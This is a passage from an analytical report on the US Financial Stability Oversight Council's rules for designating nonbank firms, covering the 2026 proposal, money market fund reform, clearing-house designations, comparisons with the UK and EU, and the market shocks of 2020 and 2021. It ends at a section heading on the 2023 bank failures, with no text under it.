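The funds' own selling adds 1.3 percentage points to the fall in the top row and 9.5 in the bottom one, so a threefold uncertainty about the effect of sales becomes a sevenfold uncertainty about the harm. Data from calm markets won't settle how large the effect is, because it depends on how many buyers remain when everyone is selling. A range like this would still be useful because it shows which number matters most and how bad things could plausibly get. Collyer had found no such estimate in the MetLife decision.

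The probability of distress is at least as hard to estimate. The Financial Stability Oversight Council checked how a commercial measure of default risk from Moody's had performed in 2008. The measure rose above 5% for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac about seven months before the government took them over. It rose above 5% for Lehman Brothers in June, which the council counted as roughly two months before the bankruptcy. It stayed below 5% for AIG until the day of the rescue.

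The council chose the 5% line, and a lower one would have given earlier warnings but more false alarms. Even so, seven months' notice would be too short for designation, since Prudential's took eleven months. A firm's accounts can also look healthy until shortly before it fails. Lehman reported $28 billion of shareholder equity on September 10, 2008. Two days later, experts from the biggest banks couldn't agree whether it was solvent, and by September 15 it was bankrupt.

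The council also worried that if people knew it designated companies partly because they might fail, a designation would look like a warning and lenders might run. The council keeps its reviews confidential, but a company may have to disclose one to its investors. None of the four designations caused a run, though the council had insisted in those cases that it wasn't judging how likely failure was.

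Supporters of a likelihood test reasonably object that, without one, a company with hardly any debt and one with leverage of 30 could both qualify for designation if their failures would do equal damage. The council replies that the Fed can write lighter rules for the safer company. That answers part of the objection, but the safer company still has to accept a second supervisor.

Cost-benefit analysis of a designation depends on the harm a crisis would cause and the probability of one, and both are uncertain. One commenter in 2023 cited an estimate that compliance with designation would have cost AIG between $100 million and $150 million a year. If a designation costs $150 million a year and a financial crisis costs $1 trillion, the designation breaks even if it lowers the annual probability of a crisis by about 1 in 6,700. If a crisis costs $20 trillion, a reduction of 1 in 133,000 is enough.

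These two crisis costs are illustrations, but real estimates also differ by trillions of dollars. One estimate the council received put the total output lost after a recent crisis at 133% of a year's gross domestic product. The compliance figure leaves out potentially larger costs, such as more expensive credit or insurance if the Fed requires much more capital. If costs reached $1.5 billion a year, the designation would have to reduce the risk by ten times as much. Nobody can measure whether supervising one insurer lowers the annual chance of a crisis by 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 500,000.

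A regulator can estimate harm within wide ranges, compare companies, and work out which assumptions would make a designation worthwhile, but it can't produce a single trustworthy figure for the expected benefit. The council largely concedes this in its 2026 proposal (Federal Register, March 30, 2026), where it describes financial stability policy as hard to quantify because it depends on rare events and on how people change their behaviour in response.

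The main dispute is over what the council should do when the analysis is inconclusive. Under the 2023 guidance, it can designate a company whose failure could be dangerous without first showing that the expected benefits justify the expected costs. The proposal would require that showing, so an inconclusive analysis would normally mean no designation. The council could count benefits that it can't express in dollars, which makes the test easier to meet. But benefits would still be harder to demonstrate than costs, because the costs fall on a known company with good reason to document them, whereas the benefit is a somewhat smaller chance of a crisis at an unknown date.

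### Four versions of the rules

The 2023 definition in the table comes from the Analytic Framework, a separate document that the council adopted on the same day as its guidance.

| | 2012 guidance | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a threat | Impairment of finance that would do "significant damage" to the economy | Impairment sufficient to do "severe damage" to the economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity | "Severe damage", as in 2019 |
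| Order of tools | No set order | Activities first, designation only in rare cases | No set order | Activities first, designation only if that doesn't work |
| Likelihood of distress | The council said it was irrelevant, but the court disagreed | Part of the analysis under the distress standard | Not part of the analysis | Part of the analysis under the distress standard |
| Cost-benefit test | None | Benefits must justify costs | None | Benefits must justify costs |
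| Steps before a final designation | Three stages, then a hearing on request | Work with existing regulators, two stages, then a hearing on request | Two stages, then a hearing on request | Work with existing regulators, stage 1 with an off-ramp of about 180 days, stage 2, then a hearing on request |

The change from "substantially impair" to "severe damage" raises the amount of harm required and changes what must be harmed. The 2023 test concerns the financial system's ability to function, while the 2026 test requires damage to the wider economy. The council therefore has to show how trouble in finance would spread to businesses and households, a link Woodall thought was missing in Prudential's case.

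The proposal also distinguishes a risk from a threat. A risk to financial stability involves potential "significant damage" to the economy, and the council could ask regulators to act on it. A threat involves "severe damage", and only a threat can justify designation, so the council could not designate a company that might do significant but not severe damage. The council defends the higher bar by arguing that it has other tools for lesser dangers and that Congress used "risk" and "threat" in different sections, so they should have different meanings.

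In 2023 the council had rejected this threshold as too high for a power meant to prevent crises. Some commenters had pointed out that section 113 applies to companies that "could" pose a threat, whereas the 2019 definition seemed to require proof that the economy would suffer severely. The 2026 version uses the phrase "the threat of an impairment", so it doesn't strictly require certainty. The effect of this change will depend on how the council and the courts interpret "severe", which the proposal doesn't define. The council asked the public to suggest criteria.

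The council would also add sharp falls in asset values and impediments to economic growth and economic security to its list of vulnerabilities. It would treat unduly burdensome regulation as a possible risk to stability. It would remove "destabilizing activities" from the list because it considered the category poorly defined and circular. The circularity criticism is fair, since calling an activity destabilizing doesn't explain how it causes instability.

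ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a new "off-ramp" option, the most original part of the proposal. After a preliminary review, the council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the danger. It would generally expect them to act within 180 days, but would allow longer if regulators needed to complete formal procedures. If the steps worked, the council could drop the case.

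This would fix the problem Woodall had complained of, that the council didn't tell companies it designated on the distress standard what to change. Under the 2023 guidance, a company can still avoid designation by reducing the danger in time. But the council doesn't expect to advise it how, delay the process while it tries, or credit it for changes it has promised but not completed.

An off-ramp works only if the company believes the council will otherwise designate it. A company that expects the later cost-benefit test to protect it from designation has less reason to make expensive changes during the 180 days. The council notes that the off-ramp could increase costs if the company doesn't fully carry out the changes or regulators take longer than planned. The proposal would not change the council's emergency power.

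The council voted unanimously on March 25, 2026, to publish the proposal, according to The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026). The comment period closed on May 14. In July, FSOC reported that staff had briefed members on the comments and that work on a final version would continue. Newsroom America reports votes only on the budget and the minutes at the September 29 meeting. The 2023 guidance therefore appears to remain in force, although the council's chair wants to replace it.

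### Companies or activities

Bessent wants the council to focus first on "specific activities and practices across markets, rather than single out individual firms". The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has long supported putting activities first.

The ten-fund example supports them. If the council designated one of the funds and the Fed limited its leverage to 5, that fund would sell 8 after the 2% shock, but each of the others would still sell 18. Total sales in the first round would fall from 180 to 170, so the price would drop by 1.7% instead of 1.8%. Investors who wanted higher returns could move their money to the other nine funds, and that might undo even this improvement. A leverage limit of 5 for all ten funds would reduce the first round of sales to 80.

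The council makes this argument more generally in the proposal. When many firms do the same thing, a rule for all of them addresses the danger, makes it harder for the business to move to the least regulated firm, and avoids penalising one company for something its competitors also do. Existing regulators usually know the companies and markets better than the council does, and they may be able to act sooner than a designation followed by new Fed rules would allow. The Fed took two years to issue its standards for GE Capital, which supports the last point.

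The law professors Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019) that the council needs both entity-based and activities-based approaches. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, one part of AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, while another lent out securities belonging to the group's insurers and invested much of the cash it received in mortgage securities. When the mortgage market collapsed, both businesses needed cash from the group at the same time. A regulator who examined each activity separately across the industry could have missed how the two combined inside AIG.

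Designation can also place one complicated company under a single supervisor without imposing new rules on harmless competitors. It is harder to avoid than a rule on activities, which a company may escape by redesigning a product. The Financial Stability Oversight Council relied on arguments like these in 2023, when it stopped giving priority to regulating activities over designating companies, but it said that it expected to keep addressing most risks through existing regulators.

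Industry groups were less willing to accept designation, even as an equal option. Commenters told the council that designation didn't suit life insurers, property insurers, reinsurers, asset managers, mortgage lenders and servicers, mutual funds, private funds, payment companies or issuers of asset-backed securities. Exempting all of them would have left the council with few large companies to designate, and it exempted none.

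The main objection to the activities-first approach is that the council can't regulate an activity. It can recommend stricter rules, but the responsible agency can decline. The 2026 proposal would let the council send an agency written notice of a risk and ask for its plans by a certain date. That would make inaction more visible, but it wouldn't let the council order anything. The council also intends to make formal recommendations only where they fit the agency's existing mandate. If no agency regulates the activity, the council can only report to Congress. Designation is valuable in that situation because it assigns a supervisor to a company that lacks one.

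As Bessent's side can point out, the agency heads sit on the council, and in principle designation stays available if they don't act. But the order of steps determines how long it takes. One commenter in 2023 cited an estimate by two former council chairs and two former Fed chairs that a designation under the 2019 process would take six years or more. That may be pessimistic, but anything over four years is longer than a presidential term, so a case that one Treasury Secretary opened would often fall to another with different priorities.

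In its economic analysis in the Federal Register, the council identifies delay as one of the proposal's main drawbacks, but thinks the benefits justify it. It makes sense to look at activities first when many firms create a danger together. Requiring that step before designation is harder to defend, because the council may know from the start that one company is the problem.

### A private credit manager under both sets of rules

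A made-up case shows how much the order matters. A private credit manager runs funds that hold $400 billion of loans to mid-sized companies. Investors supplied $300 billion, some of which they can withdraw every quarter, and banks lent the other $100 billion.

The manager isn't an obvious threat. If all the funds have the same mix of funding, the loans would have to lose 75% of their value before the banks lost anything. The bigger worry is that investors ask for their money back in a recession and the funds stop lending. Borrowers whose loans are due might then find that competing funds, which hold similar loans and face similar withdrawals, have stopped lending too.

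Under the 2023 guidance, a staff committee that monitors markets can identify the manager as a concern, and a stage 1 review can begin without a vote of the full council. Staff use public information and information regulators already have, which includes little about the loans themselves. The manager gets at least 60 days' notice before the council votes on moving to stage 2, and can present its own evidence.

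In stage 2, the council collects information directly from the manager through the OFR. This may be the first time federal officials see in detail what the funds have lent, to whom, and how they value the loans. The council also has to decide which legal entity poses the risk, since the funds own the loans and the manager mostly earns fees. It then assumes the company is in distress and asks whether this could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support the economy. It doesn't have to estimate the chance of distress or the cost of supervision.

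With nine members serving, a proposed designation needs six votes, including the chair's. Under the 2023 guidance, a designation is most likely to fail at this vote. Members could reasonably decide that investors would absorb the losses and that other lenders would replace the lost credit. If the proposal passed, the manager could request a hearing and, after a final vote to designate, sue. It would surely cite Collyer's ruling on cost, and a new judge would have to decide whether she was right.

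Under the 2026 proposal, the council would first examine the activity of lending through private funds that borrow from banks. It would ask what could trigger trouble, how the trouble would spread, how badly it would affect the financial system, and whether it could significantly damage the economy. The review could end at that stage. At the September 2026 meeting, staff presented the financial system as resilient, and the council planned only to keep monitoring it.

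If the council saw a risk that called for action, it would turn to the regulators. The SEC might require better valuations or limits on withdrawals, and the banking agencies might restrict lending to the funds. New rules often take a year or more, and while the agencies worked on them, the council would find it hard to conclude that existing regulators had failed. The case would most likely stop there. This could be a good result if the rules worked, because they would cover every private credit manager.

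The council would open stage 1 only if the regulators' response fell short. It could then offer the manager a way to avoid designation, such as reducing the funds' bank borrowing and requiring longer notice for withdrawals. If the manager made these changes within about 180 days, the risk would fall and the case would end without a designation.

If it refused, the council would have to move to stage 2 and show possible severe damage to the economy, assess the likelihood of distress, and find that the benefits justified the costs. In the proposal, the council suggests SRISK as one measure of benefit, but calculating it requires a share price. If the manager has shares, their price would mainly reflect its fee income rather than the funds' loans and debts. To estimate costs, the council suggests using the rules for banks with at least $250 billion of assets as a stand-in where a company's business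 resembles banking. That may fit the funds, which make loans, better than the manager, which collects fees.

The order of steps also affects what the council learns. The council reviews the company's own records in detail in stage 2, so under the proposal a case left to the regulators would end before that review. Unless the OFR collected the loan data separately, as it did for repo, the council would have to judge the regulators' response without knowing much about the loans.

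## Recommendations, clearing houses and similar bodies abroad

To deal with risky activities before risky companies, the council depends on regulators taking its advice. It gives that advice formally under Section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which has had one real test, over money market funds. The council also has a separate power to designate clearing houses and payment systems, which has caused far less trouble than the one it used to designate MetLife.

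### Adopt the standard or explain

Section 120, as printed in the U.S. Code, lets the council recommend that an agency apply tougher standards to a financial activity conducted by companies the agency regulates. The council must first find that the activity could create or increase the risk of "significant liquidity, credit, or other problems" spreading among financial companies, through American markets, or to low-income, minority or underserved communities. It can base the finding on how firms conduct the activity, or on the activity's scope, nature, size, scale, concentration or interconnectedness.

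A section 120 recommendation suits the ten funds better than designation, because the council wouldn't have to show that any one of them is dangerous. It is also easier to pass, since it needs only six of the ten votes, not a special majority, and the Treasury Secretary has no veto.

Before recommending standards, the council must consult the agency and invite public comment. It must take account of costs to long-term economic growth, but it can recommend banning the activity. Once the council issues a final recommendation, the agency must adopt it, adopt similar standards that the council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it won't. The council then reports to Congress on what the agency did.

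The council's 2019 guidance added a step that its 2023 guidance removed. Dinwoodie (2024), a lawyer who worked at both the Treasury and the SEC, explains in *Written Statement of Jeffrey T. Dinwoodie* that the council had to find out whether the agency receiving a recommendation would weigh the costs and benefits of acting on it. If not, the council had to do so itself.

In control terms, a recommendation acts on another controller and not on the process itself. Section 120 does not require the agency's explanation for refusing to be a good one, so the main consequence of refusing is having to defend that decision before Congress.

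### Why investors run from money market funds

A money market fund buys short-term debt from companies, banks and governments, and investors use it much like a bank account. Before 2014, the SEC let these funds round their share price to the nearest cent. A fund could therefore sell and redeem shares at $1 as long as their market value stayed within half a cent of that.

The fixed price gives investors a reason to leave first, as in the GE Capital case. Suppose a fund has 100 million shares and assets worth $99.6 million, so each share is worth 99.6 cents. Anyone who leaves still gets $1 a share. After investors have redeemed 20 million shares, the fund has $79.6 million left for 80 million shares, or 99.5 cents each. Any further withdrawals take it past the half-cent limit, where its board has to consider cutting the price. If half the investors leave, the other half own shares worth 99.2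 cents, and their loss has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 cents a share.

According to FSOC's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012), shares in the $62 billion Reserve Primary Fund fell below $1 after Lehman failed in 2008, and investors withdrew more than $300 billion from prime funds, which mainly hold corporate and bank debt. To help stop the run, the Treasury guaranteed more than $3 trillion of fund shares and the Fed set up lending programmes.

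In 2010 the SEC tightened the rules on what money market funds could own. Among other things, a fund had to keep at least 30% of its money in weekly liquid assets, meaning cash, certain government securities, and other assets that would turn into cash within five business days. Funds kept the fixed $1 share price, so investors who withdrew first still had an advantage. The council called for deeper reform in its annual reports for 2011 and 2012.

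### Three SEC commissioners say no

The SEC's staff drew up a proposal, but on August 22, 2012, the agency's chairman, Mary Schapiro, announced that three of the five commissioners would not support it (Schapiro, 2012, *Statement of SEC Chairman Mary L. Schapiro on Money Market Fund Reform*). She called off the vote because the SEC couldn't publish the plan for comment without a majority.

The three commissioners had different reasons. Jim Hamilton Blog's *Commissioners Paredes and Gallagher Issue Joint Statement on Money Fund Reform* (2012) reports that Troy Paredes and Daniel Gallagher thought the case for the changes lacked support. Luis Aguilar worried about the rest of the cash management industry. In Jim Hamilton Blog's *Commissioner Aguilar Responds to Chairman’s Statement on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012), he pointed to many similar funds that were "largely excluded from regulatory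 oversight". Stricter rules for money market funds alone might send investors to these less regulated funds.

Aguilar made a sensible systemic argument, and he wanted the SEC to publish a general discussion paper first. Schapiro replied that this wouldn't help. "The public needs concrete proposals to react to," she said, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Chairman Calls Off Vote for Money Market Fund Reform* (2012).

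The council soon came under pressure to act. The Systemic Risk Council (2012), a private group led by the former FDIC chair Sheila Bair, urged the FSOC to use its powers before another run. On September 27, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner wrote to the FSOC's members with the same request. Reed Smith's *FSOC and Money Market Fund Reform* (2012) notes that he was proposing the first use of section 120.

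The council voted on November 13 to publish proposed recommendations, and Troutman Pepper's *FSOC Recommends and Seeks Comment on Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* reports that the vote was unanimous. Treasury Department minutes show that Schapiro attended the meeting, so she evidently voted to propose recommendations to her own agency that she already supported. The opposition came from commissioners who had no seat on the council.

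The proposal offered three designs, which the council said it could also combine:

- **A floating price.** Shares would be worth whatever the fund's assets were worth, as in other mutual funds.
- **A small buffer and a delay.** The fund would keep the $1 price, but hold up to 1% of extra assets to absorb losses. It would also hold back 3% of each investor's balance above $100,000 for 30 days. Someone withdrawing $1 million would wait for $27,000 of it, and that money would be first in line for losses beyond the buffer.
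- **A larger buffer.** The fund would keep the $1 price and hold 3% of extra assets, possibly alongside other safeguards.

The council also told the SEC that if it refused, the council could consider designating funds for Fed supervision or use its separate power over payment and settlement activities, and other member agencies could act on their own. If the SEC moved ahead with meaningful reform first, the council expected to drop its recommendation.

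Fund companies criticized the procedure as well as the proposals. Lawyers for Federated Investors (2013), a large fund manager, called the council's use of section 120 arbitrary, and the Investment Company Institute (2013), the fund industry's trade group, disputed its legal basis.

### The 2014 rule

The SEC acted first, proposing new rules in June 2013 and adopting them on July 23, 2014, by three votes to two. Crane Data, which tracks the industry, reports that Gallagher, Aguilar and the new chair, Mary Jo White, voted in favour. The council never issued a final recommendation, so the SEC never had to adopt one or explain a refusal.

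The rule, as the SEC (2014) describes it, required institutional prime funds to let their share price float. Funds for individual investors and funds that held government debt could keep the $1 price. If a non-government fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30%, its board could charge investors a fee for withdrawing or impose a "gate" that stopped all withdrawals for up to ten business days. The SEC did not adopt the buffers or the delayed withdrawals that the council had suggested.

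The gates could encourage runs, because investors who think a gate is about to close will try to get out before it does. In 2012 the council asked supporters of fees or gates that applied only in a crisis to address the concern that such tools might make industry-wide runs more likely. Kara Stein, one of the two commissioners who voted against the 2014 rule, objected to the gates on similar grounds.

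### The run of March 2020

When the pandemic hit, investors again pulled money from prime funds. Schroeder and Price reported for Reuters that withdrawals were larger as a share of the funds' assets than in September 2008. Two fund sponsors had to support their own funds. The withdrawals eased after the Fed set up an emergency facility that lent to financial institutions against assets they bought from money market funds.

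The emergency tools probably made things worse. Suppose a fund has assets of 100, of which 35 are weekly liquid assets. If investors withdraw 8 and the fund pays them from those assets, it has 27 left out of 92, or 29%. It still has plenty of cash, but it is below the 30% line, so its board may suspend withdrawals. The 2014 rule also made funds publish this percentage every day, so large investors could watch it approach the line. Fund managers therefore had a reason to keep their liquid assets and sell less liquid ones, even though a liquidity reserve is meant to be used for withdrawals.

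The SEC concludes in *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) that the link between the 30% line and the emergency tools appears to have encouraged withdrawals and made managers reluctant to use their liquid assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) notes that the SEC cited few examples of funds that came near the line or crossed it. This weakens the SEC's case somewhat, though a fund whose manager refuses to use liquid assets will stay above the line for that reason.

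Regulators and the industry also disagree about how much damage the funds did to others. The President's Working Group, which consists of the heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC, found that prime funds cut their commercial paper holdings by $35 billion between March 10 and 24, about three-quarters of the fall in the whole market. The Investment Company Institute answers that in the week to March 17, the day before the Fed announced its facility, the funds cut their holdings by only $6.2 billion while investors withdrew $64 billion. The two figures cover different dates, so both can be right. The industry's figure suggests that the funds were not dumping commercial paper before the Fed stepped in, but it is little evidence of what they would have done without the Fed.

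The working group led the next round of reform, although all four of its members also sit on the council. Its December 2020 report listed ten options, including capital buffers and delayed withdrawals much like those the council had proposed in 2012. The SEC (2021) put the report out for comment. It adopted new rules on July 12, 2023, again by three votes to two (Carroll, Cohen and colleagues, 2023, *The SEC's Money Market Fund Reforms*).

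| | 2014 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | Floating for institutional prime and tax-exempt funds | No change |
| Gates | Allowed if weekly liquid assets fall below 30% | Removed |
| Fees for leaving | Up to 2% allowed below 30%, and normally 1% required below 10% | Required for institutional prime and tax-exempt funds when net withdrawals pass 5% of assets in a day |
| Minimum weekly liquid assets | 30% | 50% |
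| Minimum daily liquid assets | 10% | 25% |

The new fee deals with the incentive more directly. It charges investors who leave during heavy withdrawals for the cost of raising the cash, so those who stay don't have to pay it. The SEC first proposed doing this by adjusting the share price (swing pricing), but dropped the idea after many commenters said it would be hard to operate. The SEC again left out the buffers.

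### What the council's pressure changed

The timing suggests that the council helped to restart a stalled reform. Seven months after the council's vote, the SEC proposed a rule, and two of the three commissioners who had blocked Schapiro's plan voted for the final version. The council had given them a choice between writing a rule themselves and letting other agencies regulate part of their industry. Jacob Lew, Geithner's successor at the Treasury, praised the council's role in encouraging the SEC to act, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2014), but as the council's chair he had an interest in crediting it.

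The SEC also had a new chair by then, and in late November 2012 its economists had published a study that the three commissioners had asked for. The 2014 rule was narrower than Schapiro's plan, which helps explain why Gallagher and Aguilar could accept it. The council probably made the SEC act sooner, but it had little control over what the SEC decided.

Prime funds became a smaller part of the problem. They held about $1.7 trillion of the industry's $2.9 trillion in September 2012, and $1 trillion of $5.7 trillion in March 2023. Much of the money had moved into government funds, which gained investors in both 2008 and 2020. The 2014 rule probably caused a good part of that shift. If so, it made the system safer mainly by making prime funds less attractive.

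The council's original proposals may not have prevented the 2020 run. Institutional prime funds already had a floating price by then, and their investors ran anyway. The two proposals with buffers remain untested. A buffer protects investors from losses on a fund's assets, but in March 2020 investors worried mainly about whether they could get their cash.

### Clearing houses and payment systems

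Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act gives the council power over financial market utilities, such as clearing houses. If ten dealers all trade with one another, there are 45 pairs of dealers, and each dealer is exposed to nine others. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. This reduces the 45 links to ten and leaves each dealer exposed only to the clearing house, but if the clearing house fails, all ten dealers are in trouble at once.

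The council can designate a utility if its failure or disruption could make serious credit losses or cash shortages more likely to spread between firms or markets, and so threaten the stability of the financial system. It designated eight utilities in July 2012, and Dinwoodie reports that all eight designations were still in place in January 2024.

| Utility | Main business | Lead supervisor |
|---|---|---|
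| The Clearing House Payments Company | Large payments between banks | Fed |
| CLS Bank International | Settling currency trades | Fed |
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | Clearing futures and other derivatives | CFTC |
| ICE Clear Credit | Clearing credit default swaps | CFTC |
| The Depository Trust Company | Holding and transferring securities | SEC |
| Fixed Income Clearing Corporation | Clearing Treasury and mortgage securities | SEC |
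| National Securities Clearing Corporation | Clearing stock trades | SEC |
| The Options Clearing Corporation | Clearing stock options | SEC |

A designated utility faces stricter risk management standards, more examinations and more reporting. A clearing house, for example, must hold enough resources to survive the default of the member that would cost it the most in extreme conditions. Utilities must also give their supervisor advance notice of changes that could materially affect their risks. The Fed has a say in the standards and can join the SEC's and CFTC's examinations.

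Dinwoodie calls this power "commonly overlooked", and no utility challenged its designation in court as MetLife did. The reasons are partly inferred. The eight companies kept their existing supervisors, whereas Prudential and MetLife got a new one that knew little about insurance. Designation also benefits a utility by letting it hold an account at the Fed and borrow from it in an emergency. Few of the utilities had a close American rival that could undercut them by staying outside the rules.

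The case for designating them was also much easier to make, because the council didn't need a disputed scenario about how millions of policyholders might behave. The harm to stock trading if the company that settles the trades stopped working is obvious. Woodall's complaint about Prudential, that the council never showed how the harm would spread, would have been a weak objection here.

Title VIII also lets the council designate a payment, clearing or settlement activity instead of a company. The council put pressure on the SEC in 2012 partly by threatening to use this power, but it has never designated an activity.

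### Asset managers, stablecoins and mortgage servicers

The council's less formal efforts have had mixed results. In July 2014, after fund companies had objected strongly to designating large asset managers, it decided to study their products and activities instead, and it designated none of them. Its update of April 2016 singled out mutual funds that let investors withdraw daily while holding assets that are hard to sell, and it set up a group to study hedge fund borrowing. That October the SEC required mutual funds to manage this mismatch and limited their illiquid holdings to 15% of assets. The SEC had proposed the rule in 2015, before the council published its conclusions, so it is hard to tell which body influenced the other.

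Stablecoins, digital tokens that are meant to keep a fixed value such as $1, can suffer runs for much the same reason as money market funds. In November 2021 the President's Working Group and two banking regulators asked Congress to allow only insured banks to issue them. The council backed the request, repeated its call for legislation in later annual reports, and hinted that it might use its own powers if Congress did nothing, but it never used them. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which puts issuers under federal or state supervision and requires them to hold safe reserves for every token. However, Congress rejected the central condition of the 2021 request by letting companies other than banks issue stablecoins.

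Mortgage servicers collect borrowers' monthly payments and pass them on to investors. They often have to pay investors even when borrowers fall behind, so they can run short of cash in a downturn. The council reported in May 2024 that companies other than banks serviced more than half of American mortgage debt. It asked the states to strengthen their rules and Congress to give federal agencies more authority. It also proposed a fund, paid for by the industry, to keep a failing servicer running. Congress had not created the fund by the end of 2025.

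### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU also created bodies to oversee the whole financial system after 2008. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which got its legal powers in 2013, can order the two main British regulators to act on matters that Parliament has approved, including banks' leverage and how much people can borrow against their homes. On other matters it makes recommendations, and the regulators must follow them or explain why not.

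The committee also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must build up in good times for use in bad ones. On March 11, 2020, it cut the buffer from 1% of banks' risk-adjusted British assets to zero, effective immediately. The Bank of England said the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending. It is uncertain how much of that lending happened because of the cut, since the government began guaranteeing loans within weeks. In the United States, the Fed sets the equivalent buffer, but it had never raised it above zero and so had nothing to release.

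The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is closer to the American council. Its voting members are mostly central bank governors, and it can issue warnings and recommendations to EU institutions, governments and regulators, which have to act or explain why they haven't. In December 2012, a month after the council's proposal, it recommended that the European Commission require money market funds to have a floating price. The law the EU adopted in 2017 still let some funds that hold private debt keep a stable price within narrow limits. Investors withdrew heavily from dollar funds of this kind in March 2020, and in 2021 the ESRB recommended that the EU no longer allow the stable price. The Commission reviewed the rules in 2023 and proposed no change.

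| | American council | ESRB | Financial Policy Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it did | Proposed a floating price as one option, November 2012 | Recommended a floating price, December 2012 | Cut a capital buffer, March 2020 |
| Who had to agree | A majority of the SEC | The Commission, member states and the European Parliament | Nobody else |
| When the change took effect | October 2016 | From July 2018 | The same day |
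| What came of it | A floating price for institutional funds only | A stable price remained for some funds | The full cut |

The comparison favours the British committee, because banks don't fight a decision to relax their rules. Its recommendation on large mortgages is a better test. In June 2014 it recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages, and the regulators had applied the limit by October. They didn't have to follow the recommendation, but the heads of both regulators sat on the committee and could act on its advice, whereas Schapiro had to persuade her fellow commissioners. The government had also said it would give the committee power to order such limits, so the regulators had little to gain by resisting.

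Non-binding recommendations therefore work best when the recipients already agree or expect an order if they refuse. Otherwise they can delay and adopt only the parts they like, as happened with both recommendations on money market funds. With the power to give orders, the American council could have overruled the three commissioners in 2012. But that power would also have let the Treasury Secretary and five other officials write rules for an agency that Congress meant to be independent. They might have chosen the floating price, which failed to prevent the run in 2020.

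## The council during the shocks of 2020 to 2023, and the dispute over its worth

A council can fail to contain a danger because it lacks the power to give orders, because it doesn't see the danger, or because it sees the danger and does nothing. More power would fix only the first of these failures. Three shocks to the American financial system between March 2020 and May 2023 show which of them happened in practice.

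### March 2020: a run on the safest asset

In a panic, investors usually sell shares and buy US Treasury bonds, which raises bond prices. This happened at the start of the pandemic, and on March 9, 2020, the yield on ten-year Treasuries, which falls when their price rises, closed at 0.54%. But over the next nine days Treasuries lost value along with shares, and the yield rose to 1.18%. Companies, foreign central banks and investment funds all wanted cash, and Treasuries were their easiest assets to sell. Foreign investors alone sold about $300 billion of them that month. The dealers who normally buy and resell the bonds couldn't absorb so many sales at once.

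Hedge funds added to the selling through the Treasury basis trade. Their gross Treasury positions had doubled in two years, to about $2.4 trillion. In a basis trade, a fund might put up $2, borrow $98, buy $100 of bonds and sell futures against them. If the bonds fall by 50 cents more than the futures, the fund loses a quarter of its money, even though it did not bet on the direction of interest rates. In March 2020, the average hedge fund that traded Treasuries cut its positions by nearly a fifth.

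The Fed stopped the slide. On March 12 it offered $1.5 trillion of short-term loans against government securities. On March 15 it promised to buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries, and on March 23 it removed the limit. By early April it had bought about $1 trillion. The Fed trades government securities under its own powers, so it didn't need a vote or a recommendation from the council.

The council had noticed part of the problem, but its group on hedge fund borrowing lapsed during the first Trump administration. Its annual report of December 2019 discussed a jump in repo rates that September, which had shown how easily the market that finances these trades could seize up. But regulators couldn't yet see the uncleared repos that many hedge funds relied on, and few people had expected a rush for cash in which even foreign central banks sold Treasuries.

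The council met on March 26, 2020, and set up a task force on mortgage servicers, which were running short of cash. It did little about the Treasury market, then or later. The Congressional Research Service notes that smaller groups of regulators worked on the market's problems outside the council, and that the council's 2021 annual report highlighted those problems but made no recommendations. In December 2023 the SEC required many more Treasury trades to go through a clearing house, though it later postponed the deadlines by a year.

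The Fed therefore had the means to act in March 2020, and it used them. The council had failed earlier, when it let its work on hedge fund borrowing lapse. If it had acted on what it knew, the breakdown would probably have been milder but would still have happened, because even a strict limit on that borrowing would not have stopped the foreign sales.

### March 2021: Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money. It invested the money of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and his family, mostly through total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank typically buys shares and passes the gains and losses on to its client, who puts up only part of the price. The client isn't listed as a shareholder.

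According to federal prosecutors, Archegos had more than $35 billion of its own money and more than $160 billion of positions by March 2021. A fall of about 22% in the portfolio would wipe out that money, and much of the portfolio was in a handful of stocks. One of them, the media company ViacomCBS, lost about half its value in the week of March 22. Archegos couldn't meet its margin calls, and its banks began selling the shares. The banks that sold first had small losses or none, while the slower ones sold at prices the others had already driven down. Together they lost more than $10 billion, of which Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion.

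No public authority stepped in or needed to, because the banks absorbed the losses and the wider stock market barely reacted. But no authority had seen the positions building up. The council's published work on leverage had been about hedge funds, whose advisers report to the SEC on Form PF. The Dodd-Frank Act exempts family offices from registering as advisers, so Archegos didn't file the form. The Act also required the SEC to collect reports on swaps like these, but the reporting began only in November 2021, eleven years after the Act passed and eight months after Archegos collapsed. Each bank saw only its own trades with Archegos, which lied to the banks about the rest. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024.

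This is the clearest case among the three shocks of a danger that nobody in government saw. Complete swap reports would have shown several large banks financing the same client's bets on the same few shares, and bank supervisors could have pressed the banks to demand more collateral. The council revived its hedge fund group on March 31, 2021, five days after the banks started selling. In December the SEC proposed that investors disclose very large swap positions, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

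The council might fairly reply that Archegos wasn't a systemic event. The losses mattered mostly because they damaged Credit Suisse, which never fully regained its clients' confidence and had to sell itself to UBS, with help from the Swiss government, on March 19, 2023.

### March 2023: three bank failures

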